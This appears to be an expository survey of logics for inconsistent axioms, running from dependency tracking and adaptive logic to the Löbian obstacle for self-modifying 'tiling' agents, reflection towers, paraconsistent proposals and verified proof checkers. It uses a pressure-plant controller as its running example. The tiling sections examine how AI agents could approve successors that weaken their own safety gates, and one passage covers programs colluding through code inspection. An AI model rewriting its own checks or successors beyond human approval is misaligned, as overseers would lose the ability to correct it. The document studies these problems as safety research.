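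| Line | Statement | Derived from | Assumed to be consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tank 1 is within its limit | Facts 1 and 4, rule 1 | "Valve 1 is open", "pump 1 is running slowly" |
| 2 | Tank 2 is within its limit | Facts 3 and 5, rule 2 | "Valve 2 is open", "pump 2 is running slowly" |
| 3 | Valve 1 is open and not open | Facts 1 and 2 | Nothing |

Line 3 shows that an assumption of line 1 was wrong, so the reasoner marks line 1 as unreliable and keeps line 2. Before reaching line 3, it would have answered "yes" for tank 1.

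A later discovery can also restore a conclusion. Suppose the reasoner learns that there is a contradiction about either valve 2 or valve 3, but not which one. It has to mark line 2, which depends on valve 2. If it then finds that the contradiction concerns valve 3, it can derive the conclusion about tank 2 again.

A conclusion is final if no continuation of the proof would cause the reasoner to mark it. Horsten and Welch proved that no algorithm can identify the final conclusions in general. This holds even in propositional logic if there are infinitely many premises, and in first-order logic with only finitely many.

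Their result is exact for the strategy in the table, which treats every suspect statement as unreliable. Another strategy considers only interpretations with as few contradictions as possible. Verdée (2009), in *Adaptive logics using the minimal abnormality strategy are Pi11-complex*, corrected their result for this strategy and showed that its final conclusions can be too complex for any formula of arithmetic to define.

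Horsten and Welch took this complexity as a reason to doubt that adaptive logic describes how people reason. *Yes fellows, most human reasoning is complex* (2009) replies that, complex or not, these logics capture kinds of reasoning common in science and everyday life. That is a good answer for a scientist, who can retract a conclusion next year, but it helps a plant controller much less.

### Active logic

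Active logic treats reasoning as something that takes time. At each step, the program applies its rules once to the statements it held at the step before. In a simple version, it also carries those earlier statements forward, except any two that directly contradict each other.

At step 1, the program infers that both tanks are within their limits. It also detects the conflict between facts 1 and 2 and drops both. Dropping them this early blocks the usual argument for explosion. The program can infer "valve 1 is open or Q" at step 1, but to infer Q at step 2 it would need "valve 1 is not open", which it has dropped. However, the program keeps its conclusion about tank 1 unless it has recorded that the conclusion came from fact 1.

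The contradiction can also trigger a response. In *Consistency at the Core of Commonsense* (2011), Perlis regards it as a clue that something needs attention, and proposes a few general strategies, such as trying again, asking for help or giving up. Here the program could ask an operator to inspect valve 1. Perlis reports that systems with a separate component for these strategies have worked in a range of domains, and the separation protects the component from contradictions in the knowledge base. He expected the approach to work with large knowledge bases too, but had no data on this.

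The table lists the answers and each method's worst-case difficulty. For the logics and subset methods, this is the difficulty of deciding what follows from a finite set of propositional statements.

| Method | Tank 1 within limit? | Tank 2 within limit? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical logic | Yes and no | Yes and no | coNP-complete |
| Belnap, rules as disjunctions | No answer | No answer | coNP-complete |
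| Belnap, rules as instructions | Yes | Yes | Fast |
| Some maximal consistent subset | Yes | Yes | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, thought to be harder than coNP |
| Every maximal consistent subset | No answer | Yes | Π₂ᵖ-complete, also thought to be harder |
| Every repair | No answer | Yes | From one pass through the data to undecidable |
| Truth maintenance | Yes, given fact 1 | Yes, given fact 3 | Exponential for full labels |
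| Adaptive logic | Yes, then withdrawn | Yes | Undecidable for infinitely many premises |
| Active logic | Yes, unless traced to fact 1 | Yes | Each step is fast, but a contradiction may take many steps to appear |

### From facts to axioms

Removing both valve readings from the example would leave everything about tank 2 unchanged. The axioms of arithmetic are much harder to separate. If Peano arithmetic (PA) is inconsistent, one of its maximal consistent subsets omits only the axiom that 0 is not a successor, because all the other axioms are true in a world where 0 is the only number and is its own successor. In that world 0 = 1, so a reasoner that accepted only what every maximal consistent subset implies could not conclude that 0 and 1 are different.

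Roos's ranking would help, because mathematicians would surely rather give up induction on some complicated formula than the axiom that 0 is not a successor. If the contradiction needed the induction axioms of IΣ₅, a ranking that put simpler induction first would preserve at least IΣ₄. But the formal method only applies the ranking, which comes from mathematicians' judgement about which axioms are safest.

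The outcome also depends on how the information is divided. If the sensors had sent the readings of valves 1 and 2 as one message, a repair that deleted the message would also remove fact 3, and the answer for tank 2 would no longer be certain. Similarly, logicians can write all the axioms of IΣ₅ as a single sentence. If that sentence is contradictory, the only consistent subset of this one-axiom theory is the empty set.

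Contradictions are also harder to detect in a rich mathematical theory than in a database. A program can find two positions for one valve by comparing database rows, but to construct a maximal consistent subset of a rich theory, it would have to determine which sets of axioms are consistent, which no algorithm can do in general. Truth maintenance, adaptive logic and active logic avoid this problem by responding only after someone derives a contradiction, so they give no protection before then.

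A reasoner may also hold beliefs that together imply a contradiction but never combine them. *A Closure-Based Semantics for Inconsistency Tolerant Agents* (Gutsche, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who finds a restaurant cheap and expects Bob to agree. She also believes that if Bob calls something cheap, she finds it expensive. She doesn't notice the contradiction if she never uses both beliefs about Bob together.

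Mathematicians have sometimes worked successfully with separate parts of an inconsistent theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a method called "chunk and permeate", which divides the theory into consistent chunks and lets only selected results pass between them. To find the slope of x² in the early calculus, the first chunk includes the assumption that the small quantity h is non-zero, so ((x + h)² − x²)/h = 2x + h. Only this equation passes to the second chunk, where h is 0 and the slope is therefore 2x. This works because people knew where to divide the theory. Nobody could divide PA this way today, since nobody knows of a contradiction in it.

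### What dependency records can still do

A system can keep dependency records without knowing whether its axioms are consistent. Each time a proof checker accepts a theorem, it can store the axioms that the proof used, including the axioms behind any earlier theorems it cites. If someone later finds a contradiction and decides which axiom to remove, the plant's engineers can immediately list the settings whose proofs used that axiom, suspend those, and keep the rest. Heck had to reconstruct these dependencies by hand for Frege's theorems.

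The records need to be detailed. Suppose the plant has 10,000 certified settings, and someone finds a contradiction that depends on induction for one complicated formula. If the records list only "induction", nearly all the settings may lose their certificates, compared with perhaps 40 if the records specify the formula. The Lean proof assistant can already list the axioms behind any theorem, but the list leaves out rules built into the kernel, such as those for universes, so it would not show which theorems a fault in one of those rules affected.

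The remaining axioms may contain another contradiction. A record cannot undo a valve change that the controller has already made, but it does make recovery much faster. The engineers could also look for a second proof, from weaker axioms, for the settings the plant most needs. Those settings could then stay in use even if the first proof's axioms failed.

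## Self-modifying agents that trust their successors to a finite depth

If a controller can replace its own software, one bad proof may affect every later decision. The new software might have a weaker gate or none, and it might not keep the dependency records that engineers would need to undo the damage. One safeguard is to require a proof that the replacement is safe before the controller installs it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, found that the obvious kind of proof is unavailable even when the axioms are consistent.

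### Why an agent cannot approve its own copy

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model, an agent has a goal and a theory T, and takes an action only if it proves in T that the action will achieve the goal. Building a successor counts as an action. They call such agents "tiling" because each may build a close copy of itself, which builds another, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The parent should not have to predict its successor's exact actions, because a successor that predictable would hardly be more capable than the parent. So the parent must rely on general facts about the successor's code.

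Suppose the plant's controller, C, considers installing C′, which has the same gate and the same theory T but a faster proof search. Let Safe(*a*) now mean that the pressure never passes the limit after action *a*, which can be a valve change or an installation.

1. From the code of C′, C proves in T that if C′ takes action *a*, then T proves Safe(*a*).
2. C needs the stronger conclusion that if C′ takes action *a*, then Safe(*a*).
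3. The missing link is "if T proves Safe(*a*), then Safe(*a*)", for every action *a* that C′ might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this link only for actions that it already proves safe.
5. Some of the possible actions would burst the tank, and T does not prove those safe unless it is unsound. So C cannot complete the argument, and it refuses to install C′.

Anyone who trusts T would accept line 3. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the difficulty the Löbian obstacle, and it blocks even an exact copy of C.

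If a designer adds line 3 to T as an axiom, T becomes inconsistent. The derivation is short and uses a particular setting *b* that bursts the tank.

1. Gödel's coding provides a statement L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then Safe(*b*)".
2. If T proves L, then T also proves "if T proves L, then Safe(*b*)", and it proves that it proves L. Together these give a proof of Safe(*b*). T can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves Safe(*b*)".
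3. With the new axiom, T proves "if T proves L, then Safe(*b*)".
4. That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. T can confirm that it has proved L, so by line 3 it proves Safe(*b*).

The argument resembles Curry's paradox, with provability in place of truth. The axiom was meant to let the controller trust its copy, but it also makes the controller willing to burst the tank.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a fallback action, such as doing nothing. An untrusted component called the suggester proposes another action, with a proof that this action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. If the proof fails the check, the agent takes the fallback action. Such an agent using ZFC cannot approve a successor with the same design. In this model, leaving the code unchanged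 is also a choice of successor, so the obstacle affects any agent that must rely on its own later decisions.

The fallback action protects against missing or faulty proofs, but not against inconsistent axioms. If ZFC were inconsistent, the suggester could supply a valid proof for any action.

Another way around the obstacle is to let the successor reason but not act. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, suggests that this might mean restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. In the plant, C′ would search for proofs while the old gate checked each one and moved the valves. C would not need to trust everything C′ might prove, because it would see the proofs. This is sensible if nobody needs to replace the gate, but the controller could never approve a change to its checker or axioms, which are the parts that would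 need repair after a contradiction.

### A tower three levels high

A simpler remedy is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T(0) be PA. For each k, let T(k+1) be T(k) plus a reflection principle that T(k) is sound: for every formula A(x) and every number n, if T(k) proves A(n), then A(n). Suppose the controller starts with T(3).

| Controller | Theory | Successor it can approve | Rewrites left |
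|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | T(3) | C2, because T(3) includes "T(2) is sound" | 3 |
| C2 | T(2) | C1, because T(2) includes "T(1) is sound" | 2 |
| C1 | T(1) | C0, because T(1) includes "PA is sound" | 1 |
| C0 | PA | None that uses PA | 0 |

C3 proves from C2's code that C2 acts only when T(2) proves the action safe. Since T(3) includes the principle that T(2) is sound, C3 concludes that everything C2 does will be safe and installs it. This includes installing C1, so C3 needs no separate argument about later generations. C0 can still change valves, but it cannot approve a copy of itself. PA does prove the soundness of each of its fragments, so C0 could install a controller that uses a fragment such as IΣ₅, but a chain of such replacements is also finite.

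Each step down also gives up some theorems. PA proves Goodstein's theorem separately for each starting number, and it can prove that it does this for every starting number. T(1) includes the principle that PA is sound, so it can conclude that the theorem holds for all starting numbers. PA cannot prove this general statement, so a controller that moves from T(1) to PA loses it.

An agent can rewrite itself only finitely many times, even if there are infinitely many levels. A theory that contains every T(n) can justify trusting any of them, but the agent's controller must choose a particular one for its successor. If it chooses T(1,000,000), a million rewrites remain. Starting at a higher ordinal only postpones this choice, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

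Fallenstein and Soares find the tower unsatisfactory because it permits only a fixed number of rewrites. In practice, that number could be very large. If a controller used up one level per second because each decision relied on the next, a million levels would last less than twelve days, but a trillion would last more than 30,000 years. The definition of T(n) is no harder to write down for a trillion than for three, but the designer has to accept a trillion reflection principles, each of which assumes that everything below it is sound.

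### The procrastination paradox

An agent that fully trusted its own copy could put off its task forever. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose goal is for a certain button to be pressed at some time, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing and keep the same code. It reasons as follows:

1. If the agent waits now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that waiting again still leads to a press.
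2. Its proofs are correct, so in either case the button gets pressed.
3. Waiting now is therefore fine.

The same argument works at every later step, so the agent never presses the button. An agent that uses ZFC cannot justify line 2, so it presses the button immediately. Fallenstein and Soares see the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox, and warn that any way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. A probabilistic system that Paul Christiano and others designed to get around the obstacle has almost the same problem.

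The finite tower avoids this, since an agent that starts with T(3) and moves down a level each time it waits can wait at most three times. When it reaches PA, it has to press the button. If PA proved that waiting was fine, the agent would make the same choice at every later step, and PA would have proved something false.

The plant's safety goal, "the pressure never passes the limit", is a universal arithmetical statement, whereas "the button eventually gets pressed" is like the claim that a computation halts. Because of this difference, an agent can trust a successor's safety proofs without trusting its claims that it will eventually do something.

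### Theories that vouch for one another without end

Numbering the theories upward does not work as a way to avoid running out. Each T(n) would include the principle that T(n+1) is sound, so a controller using T(0) could install one using T(1), and so on forever. But all these theories have the same axioms apart from the index, so T(0) can prove that any proof in T(0) becomes a proof in T(1) if one adds 1 to every index. Since T(0) includes the principle that T(1) is sound, it can then prove its own soundness, and by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

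Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe a repair that makes each principle conditional. T(n) includes "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then T(n+1) is sound". A computer can check the condition for any particular n, so each controller can approve the next. But T(0) cannot prove that the condition holds for every n, which it would need to do to shift all the indexes at once.

The repaired theories are consistent if ZFC is, but T(0) proves that ZFC is inconsistent. This is because T(0) proves that the old argument would yield a contradiction if every n met the condition, and therefore that some n fails it. Weaver calls the constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor".

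As with PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", the controller could still rely on a proof that the pressure never passes the limit, but not on a proof that the relief valve will eventually open.

The paper's other method, parametric polymorphism, adds a symbol κ to the language to stand for an unspecified natural number. It also adds a self-trust principle: if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves A, then A holds with κ−1 in place of κ. Each application of the principle uses up one unit of κ.

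The theory is consistent because its axioms are true for every value of κ. The proof is by induction. When κ = 0, the new principle applies to nothing, so all the axioms are true. If the axioms are true when κ = n, then every theorem is also true when κ = n, which is what the principle requires when κ = n + 1.

The controller's goal becomes keeping the pressure below the limit for the next κ steps. Suppose C has checked the first step, during which it installs C′. C′ acts only on a proof that the pressure will stay below the limit for κ steps. Since C and C′ use the same theory, C can apply the principle to conclude that the pressure stays below the limit for κ−1 steps after the installation, which makes κ steps including the first. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. From outside the theory, we can see that the result holds for every value of κ, so the plant is safe however long it runs.

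Parent and successor can therefore share one theory, and trust doesn't run out after a finite number of successors. The theory never proves that κ is greater than 0, so it cannot apply the principle unconditionally and thus avoids Löb's theorem. However, the designer must express each goal in steps, and it is unclear what it would mean for an agent to believe something about κ.

Benja Fallenstein later constructed an infinite sequence of theories with no false theorems, in which each theory proves that the next one's theorems are true, though only for universal arithmetical statements. As Fallenstein and Soares explain, this covers goals such as "up to time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world", for every *t*, provided a computer can simulate the environment. An agent can then justify an unlimited series of rewrites. The button goal is not a universal statement, so the agent cannot use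 this principle to put off the task.

They also adapt the method to an agent that compares rewards. If later rewards are discounted enough to keep the total finite, one can calculate the most that steps after any given time could add. The claim that an action does at least as well as the fallback then becomes a series of finite comparisons, one for each pair of cut-off times. In a computable environment with suitable discount factors, this claim has the universal form that Fallenstein's theories can handle.

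### How a contradiction moves through a tower

In the finite tower that starts from PA, as on the ladder of standard theories, contradictions spread only upward. If T(2) is inconsistent, so is T(3), but PA and T(1) may still be consistent.

The controllers, however, use the levels in the opposite order. C3 and C2 run first, and both would use inconsistent theories. C2 may have installed C1 because of a worthless proof, so the program now running may not be a gate that uses T(1). The lower theory survives, but the engineers cannot rely on the controller to reach it. They need a copy of C1 or C0 that they stored before the first rewrite, and a way to install it from outside.

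Adding reflection can also make a consistent theory inconsistent. Let B be PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". B is consistent if PA is.

1. B proves that PA is inconsistent.
2. B proves that it contains all of PA's axioms, so it also proves that B is inconsistent.
3. Now add the reflection principle "B is consistent".
4. The new theory proves both that B is consistent and that it is not, so it proves every statement.

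A gate that used B would make no false safety claims about the simulated plant, despite B's false axiom, because B is consistent. But suppose a designer wants self-modification and adds a level of reflection to get it, in the form of the true statement that B is consistent. The gate can then approve any setting, including one that bursts the tank, so the addition has made a harmless false axiom dangerous.

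But the added level also makes the false axiom much easier to notice, because it leads to a contradiction in a few lines, while B alone never produces one. More generally, if the axioms of an arithmetical theory such as PA are true of the natural numbers, then so are the principle that the theory is sound and every principle above it in the tower. A contradiction anywhere in the tower therefore shows that the theory proves something false. It does not show that the theory is inconsistent, so its theorems about what never happens may still be correct.

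Some false axioms don't show up this way at any finite height. Suppose ZFC is consistent and the base is PA with the false axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". The soundness of this base follows from the soundness of PA together with the same axiom, and the argument repeats at every level. A contradiction at any level would therefore mean that some tower over PA proves ZFC consistent. But ZFC proves everything those towers prove, so it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

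Engineers could use both properties by giving the gate the lowest theory that proves enough safe settings and running a separate search for contradictions several levels up. If the search found one, the gate could stop or request help while the engineers examined the base. The search would never open the gate, so a contradiction in the higher theories could not make the gate permit an unsafe setting. But a controller that must also approve its successors needs some of the higher levels itself.

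### The paraconsistent draft

Another option is to use a logic that tolerates any contradictions that result from trusting one's own theory. *Paraconsistent Tiling Agents (Very Early Draft)*, posted by the pseudonymous IAFF User 4 on 2 April 2015 and listed in LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* index of forum posts, uses an arithmetic called PA⋆, based on the Logic of Paradox (LP). PA⋆ has a truth predicate and proves, for every statement A, that "A is true" holds if and only if A does. The author argues from this that a parent can prove whatever its successor can prove.

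Löb's theorem would normally make such a theory trivial. In the comments under *Paraconsistent Tiling Agents*, the author argues that Löb's theorem must fail in PA⋆, since PA⋆ has the truth principle and is not trivial, but is unsure which step of the proof fails. One suggestion is that the single statement "if A and (if A, then B), then B" must fail if the logic is to avoid Curry's paradox. Another is that the logic may not provide the self-referential statement L.

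A simpler explanation is that LP's ordinary conditional does not permit the last step of the derivation about setting *b*, which infers Safe(*b*) from "if T proves L, then Safe(*b*)" and "T proves L". But the same restriction would prevent a parent from using its trust in its successor. The parent could accept "if my successor proves Safe(*a*), then Safe(*a*)" and confirm that the successor had proved Safe(*a*), but still could not conclude that *a* is safe.

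The author recognises that a stronger conditional would have to avoid contraction, but also suggests that the conditional from the three-valued logic RM3 might work. That conditional is the implication in Meyer's two-number model, and it permits both modus ponens and contraction. Curry's paradox therefore seems to rule it out in a theory with this truth principle.

One reader asked whether a proof in PA⋆ guarantees truth for any class of statements, perhaps the universal ones. If it doesn't, the agent may achieve its goal no better than an agent that uses an inconsistent theory, namely PA extended with a statement that the extended theory is itself consistent.

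This is a serious objection. Consistency guarantees that PA's universal theorems are true, whereas PA⋆ might prove both that every number passes a check and that 4,718 fails it, and go on working. The author did not name a class of reliable statements, but remarked elsewhere in the discussion that most of PA⋆ is consistent. Even if so, the controller would need to know whether a particular safety theorem lies in the consistent part.

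Another objection concerned the rule for acting. The agent takes an action if it proves "this action achieves the goal", even if it can also prove "this action leads to the goal not being achieved". The draft proposed that the agent could act differently on noticing the contradiction, but a reader pointed out that nothing in its design does any noticing. The reader suggested a stricter rule, which requires a proof of

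(*a* → G) and not (*a* → not-G),

where G is the goal. The reader also expected this to bring back many of the old difficulties, because it is hard to say "consistently" in a paraconsistent logic.

The author thought the rule might work and should perhaps be a requirement, since otherwise the agents would take actions they can prove will fail. The author also thought it would not bring back the Löbian obstacle, because the truth principle does not depend on the rule for acting. The rule only requires "*a* → G" to be true and not also false, and LP has a truth value for that.

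LP does have that value, but the formula doesn't require it. Suppose the agent takes action *a* and G is both true and false. With LP's ordinary conditional, "*a* → G" and "*a* → not-G" then each have the value both. Negation leaves that value unchanged, so the whole formula also has the value both, which LP accepts. The stricter rule can therefore permit an action it was meant to exclude.

The agent could instead use the same remedy as the bare gate, which is to search for a proof of "*a* → not-G" as well and refuse the action if it finds one. But this would complicate trust in a successor, because the parent would have to reason about which proofs the successor will fail to find.

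The author called the draft's section on these problems unpolished and its solutions very preliminary. The discussion established that PA⋆ can contain a contradiction without becoming trivial, but not that an agent could safely act on PA⋆'s theorems.

### Proving that a proof will exist

In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) takes up an older suggestion for letting an agent accept a copy of itself. A program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program as its successor. It should take the chocolate, and so should every program in any chain of successors.

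In the first version, the program accepts a successor only if it proves that every chain starting from that successor keeps taking chocolate. It cannot prove this about itself, because it would have to trust its own later proofs. Payor instead calls a program "good" if it takes chocolate and every successor it accepts is provably good. The program accepts exactly those successors that it can prove good. It can therefore prove from its own code that it is good, so it accepts itself.

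The program now has to show only that its later proofs will exist, not that they are correct. People outside the program have to assume that the proofs can be trusted. Payor calls the method brittle. For example, the program rejects a successor that accepts others based on a proof that a proof exists.

Under the new standard, Payor's program would also need axioms that, besides being consistent, make no false claims about which proofs exist. If a computer can check what each program answers, the original standard is a universal statement, so it is true if a consistent theory proves it. The new standard includes the claim that certain proofs exist, and a consistent theory can prove such a claim even when it is false. With the theory B, which proves that every statement has a proof, the program would accept a successor that takes chocolate but accepts any successor of its own. That successor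 could then install one that refuses chocolate.

### From proof to probability

Much of the recent work has moved away from requiring proofs. Abram Demski, who has worked on tiling for many years, wrote in a comment on *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach. He thought probabilistic results could be strong enough, with solutions that looked less suspicious. He also preferred proving safety properties of a whole system to proving a safety condition for every action. He said he knew of nobody else from the earlier work who was still studying tiling.

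According to the summary in *Tiling Without Omniscience* (2026), Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport have since proved that an agent following one version of updateless decision theory has no strict preference for modifying itself, if it has a coherent prior and is logically omniscient. Such an agent judges each action by its expected utility under its original beliefs, without updating them on what it has observed. Logical omniscience means knowing every consequence of what one believes, which removes the Löbian obstacle. A coherent prior also cannot give probability 1 to inconsistent axioms, so the theorem does not cover that case. *Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to weaken the assumption of omniscience.

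The first version of this work treated self-modification as a separate kind of action whose effects are known and certain. In *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), Demski describes a later paper, *Communication & Trust*, in which any action may have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This is closer to the plant, where an ordinary valve change could cause a power surge that damages the controller. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile for a research training programme, he now asks when one reasoner that assigns probabilities to unproved statements should trust another, with one representing human scientific progress and the other AI progress.

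*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the Löbian obstacle as ruling out full certification of a successor, and accepts approximate trust over a limited period instead. This limit resembles the finite tower, but the agent must renew its trust by some other means when the period ends.

Other researchers have continued to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they can express statements about themselves, and proposes two weaker logics that avoid this. In *Computable Quantification in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic*, Ford (2026) allows some statements to be neither true nor false, whereas LP allows some to be both. In Ford's arithmetic, a universal statement is true when the system's proof search certifies the general case, and false when the search refutes the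 statement for a particular number. The system still proves that any two numbers have a sum and a product.

Löb's theorem can also help programs trust one another. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies programs that can read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. One of them, DupocBot, cooperates only if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. When two copies of DupocBot meet, each one's search succeeds only if the other's does, and a version of Löb's theorem shows that both find a proof and cooperate. The guarantee that no opponent can exploit DupocBot assumes its theory is sound. If the axioms are inconsistent, DupocBot could find a short "proof" that a hostile opponent will cooperate, and then cooperate with that opponent and be exploited.

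## Proof checkers verified level by level: Milawa, HOL Light and Candle

The tiling agents are mathematical models, but some working proof checkers replace themselves with more powerful versions, and researchers have proved theorems about the code of other checkers. These systems use two kinds of reflection. Conservative reflection installs a new checker that accepts shorter proofs but proves no new theorems. Strengthening reflection adds an assumption, such as the existence of a very large set, from which a system can prove that its old theorems are true. Only strengthening reflection can introduce a contradiction.

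### Milawa's eleven levels

Milawa is a theorem prover that Jared Davis modelled on ACL2, an established prover for hardware and software. Its logic describes recursive functions on natural numbers, symbols and ordered pairs, and allows induction along the ordinals below ε0, which Gentzen also used. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) explains that the kernel has 1,700 lines of Lisp, the first 800 of which define a checker that accepts only proofs with every step written out.

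Even simple inferences take several steps in this form. For example, this is how the first checker gets from "A or B" to "B or A":

1. A or B (given).
2. Not-A or A (a basic rule).
3. B or A (by the cut rule, which combines "A or B" and "not-A or C" into "B or C").

The second checker accepts this as a single step and has 25 other shortcuts. Before the kernel will switch to a new checker, the user has to prove the "fidelity claim" that whenever the new checker accepts a proof, the first checker would accept some proof of the same conclusion. The current checker has to accept the proof of this claim.

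Milawa goes through eleven levels in this way. The last one accepts whole proof strategies, such as rewriting and splitting into cases, as single steps. Davis and Myreen measured one moderately difficult proof at each level.

| Level | What it adds | Size of the proof (million ordered pairs) | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic rules | Construction failed with over 25 GB of memory in use | – |
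| 2 | Simple rules for "and", "or" and "not" | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| 3 | Rules for equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 89 minutes |
| 7 | Splitting into cases | 222 | 31 minutes |
| 9 | Simple rewriting | 129 | 7 minutes |
| 11 | All remaining strategies | 27 | Under 3 minutes |

The fidelity proof for level 2 is 1.7 GB, and the proofs for all the levels contain 13,563 theorems and total 8.4 GB. The finished prover found these proofs itself and wrote them out for the earlier checkers, according to Kookamara, the site that hosts Milawa's documentation.

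It is unclear how much other provers would gain from this method. In 1995, John Harrison reviewed many proposals for reflection and found no evidence that reflection had ever made an otherwise infeasible proof feasible. Milawa looks like a counterexample, but its basic proofs are unusually long, and its first checker needs the whole proof at once, whereas provers such as HOL Light can discard each step after checking it.

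Switching checkers adds no axioms, but defining a new function does, so the kernel first requires a proof that the function always terminates. Without this requirement, a user could define f(x) = f(x) + 1 and contradict the theorem that no number equals its own successor.

### How Milawa avoids the Löbian obstacle

The plant's controller could not approve its own copy because it needed to prove "if T proves Safe(*a*), then Safe(*a*)". Milawa's fidelity claim is only that the first checker would accept a proof of A, which is weaker than claiming that A is true. Milawa's users already trust what the first checker proves, so they don't have to justify that trust within the logic. Payor's chocolate-taking programs use a similar idea. A controller could use Milawa's method to install a faster checker, but not to adopt new axioms.

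However, the fidelity claim has the same weakness as Payor's standard, because it is a claim that certain proofs exist. If a kernel of the same design used B, the consistent theory with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", it could accept a fidelity claim for a checker that approves everything, including 0 = 1.

A stricter kernel could require an explicit program that translates each newly accepted proof into the basic form, and a proof that the translation is always correct. If the program is certain to finish, its correctness is a universal claim, so once proved, it is true if the logic is consistent. Davis wrote such translators for all of Milawa's strategies, but the kernel requires only the weaker claim.

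### From Milawa's logic to machine code

Davis and Myreen ruled out this problem for Milawa by using HOL4, a prover for higher-order logic (HOL), to prove that Milawa's logic is sound. HOL lets one generalise over functions and sets as well as individual objects, and its consistency strength lies between those of second-order arithmetic and ZFC. They also proved that the kernel's code follows Milawa's logic and that Jitawa, a Lisp system of 8,200 machine instructions, runs the code correctly.

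Together, these results show that on any input, Milawa either stops with an error message or reports only true theorems, whichever checkers the user has installed. It stops if it runs out of memory or a number gets too large. A program that always stopped with an error would also meet this guarantee, but Milawa on Jitawa completes all eleven levels in about five days.

The work took about four person-years. It uncovered two minor bugs in the kernel that careful readers had missed, though neither seems to have allowed a false theorem. Users still have to trust HOL4 and the software it runs on, the mathematical model of the processor, the operating system, about 400 lines of unverified start-up code, and the definitions in the final theorem.

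If Milawa's logic were inconsistent, HOL would be too, because HOL proves that Milawa's logic is sound. The first checker would already accept a proof of every statement, so the higher levels would not make any more statements provable, though they would make proofs of false statements shorter and probably easier to find.

Recovery would be laborious, because a level 11 proof doesn't show which basic axioms its strategies used. Expanding the proof would show them, but the expanded proof may be too large to construct. The fidelity proofs might also depend on the bad axiom. The simplest repair would be to remove the axiom, rebuild all eleven levels and recheck every stored theorem.

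### HOL Light's proofs about itself

HOL Light is another prover for higher-order logic. Its kernel has only about 400 lines of code in the language OCaml, and no other part of the program can create a theorem. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, HOL cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. In 2006, Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, proved two results that come close:

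- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.
- HOL with an extra axiom, called I, proves that HOL is consistent.

HOL builds all its types from truth values and "individuals" by repeatedly forming function types. The axiom of infinity states that there are infinitely many individuals. Without it, we can suppose there is only one, which makes every type finite. There are 2 truth values, 4 functions from truth values to truth values, 16 functions from those 4 functions to truth values, and so on. All these types fit inside any infinite set, and HOL with the axiom proves that infinite sets exist.

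With the axiom of infinity, the types include the natural numbers, all sets of natural numbers, all sets of those sets, and so on. HOL cannot prove that any one set is large enough to contain them all. Axiom I asserts that there is one, a set that is larger than the natural numbers and larger than the power set (the set of all subsets) of any set smaller than itself. Mathematicians would consider this a modest assumption, because ZFC proves that such a set exists.

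The second result gives little reason to trust HOL's axioms, because anyone who accepts that HOL with axiom I is consistent already accepts that HOL is consistent. The result is much more useful as a check on the program, because Harrison formalised a detailed model of the kernel's code, and the proof would have failed if that code allowed a contradiction.

Almost all earlier bugs in the code of HOL provers involved renaming variables. For example, a function might take a truth value called *x*, ignore it, and return a different variable, also called *x*, whose type is unspecified. If a user then sets that type to truth values, the two variables become the same unless the kernel renames one, and the function returns its input instead of ignoring it. Such a bug would lead to a contradiction even without the axiom of infinity, so the first result is useful here too.

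A bug in HOL Light could have let through a faulty proof of these results. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would affect this proof. Isabelle/HOL, a prover with a quite different internal design, can also recheck HOL Light's proofs. That protects against bugs but not against an inconsistency in HOL, since the two provers use similar logics. The 2006 work also left out the rules for defining new constants and types, and did not model OCaml in full.

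If HOL is inconsistent, neither of Harrison's proofs is evidence of anything. But his argument for HOL without the axiom of infinity needs only finite sets, so someone could repeat it in primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA). Nelson would still have objected, because the sizes of the types grow like exponential towers of 2s. This weaker HOL could then serve as a fallback. It would still handle a controller with a fixed, finite number of states, but lose the type of natural numbers and everything that depends on it.

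### Reflection from large cardinals

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented a reflection principle of the form "if HOL proves A, then A" in HOL4. They call the logic they work in "outer HOL" and the copy of it that they reason about "inner HOL". The argument has four steps:

1. Assume that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal larger than the type of individuals. This is an uncountable size that is larger than the power set of anything smaller, and that cannot be reached by combining fewer sets that are each smaller.
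2. Use a set of this size to build a model of inner HOL whose objects match those of outer HOL.
3. If inner HOL proves A, then A is true in every model, including this one.
4. A program of about 1,800 lines produces a proof that A is true in this model exactly when A holds in outer HOL. So A holds.

This assumes much more than Harrison's axiom I. ZFC cannot prove that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists unless ZFC is inconsistent, and Fallenstein and Kumar acknowledge that a model of HOL needs less.

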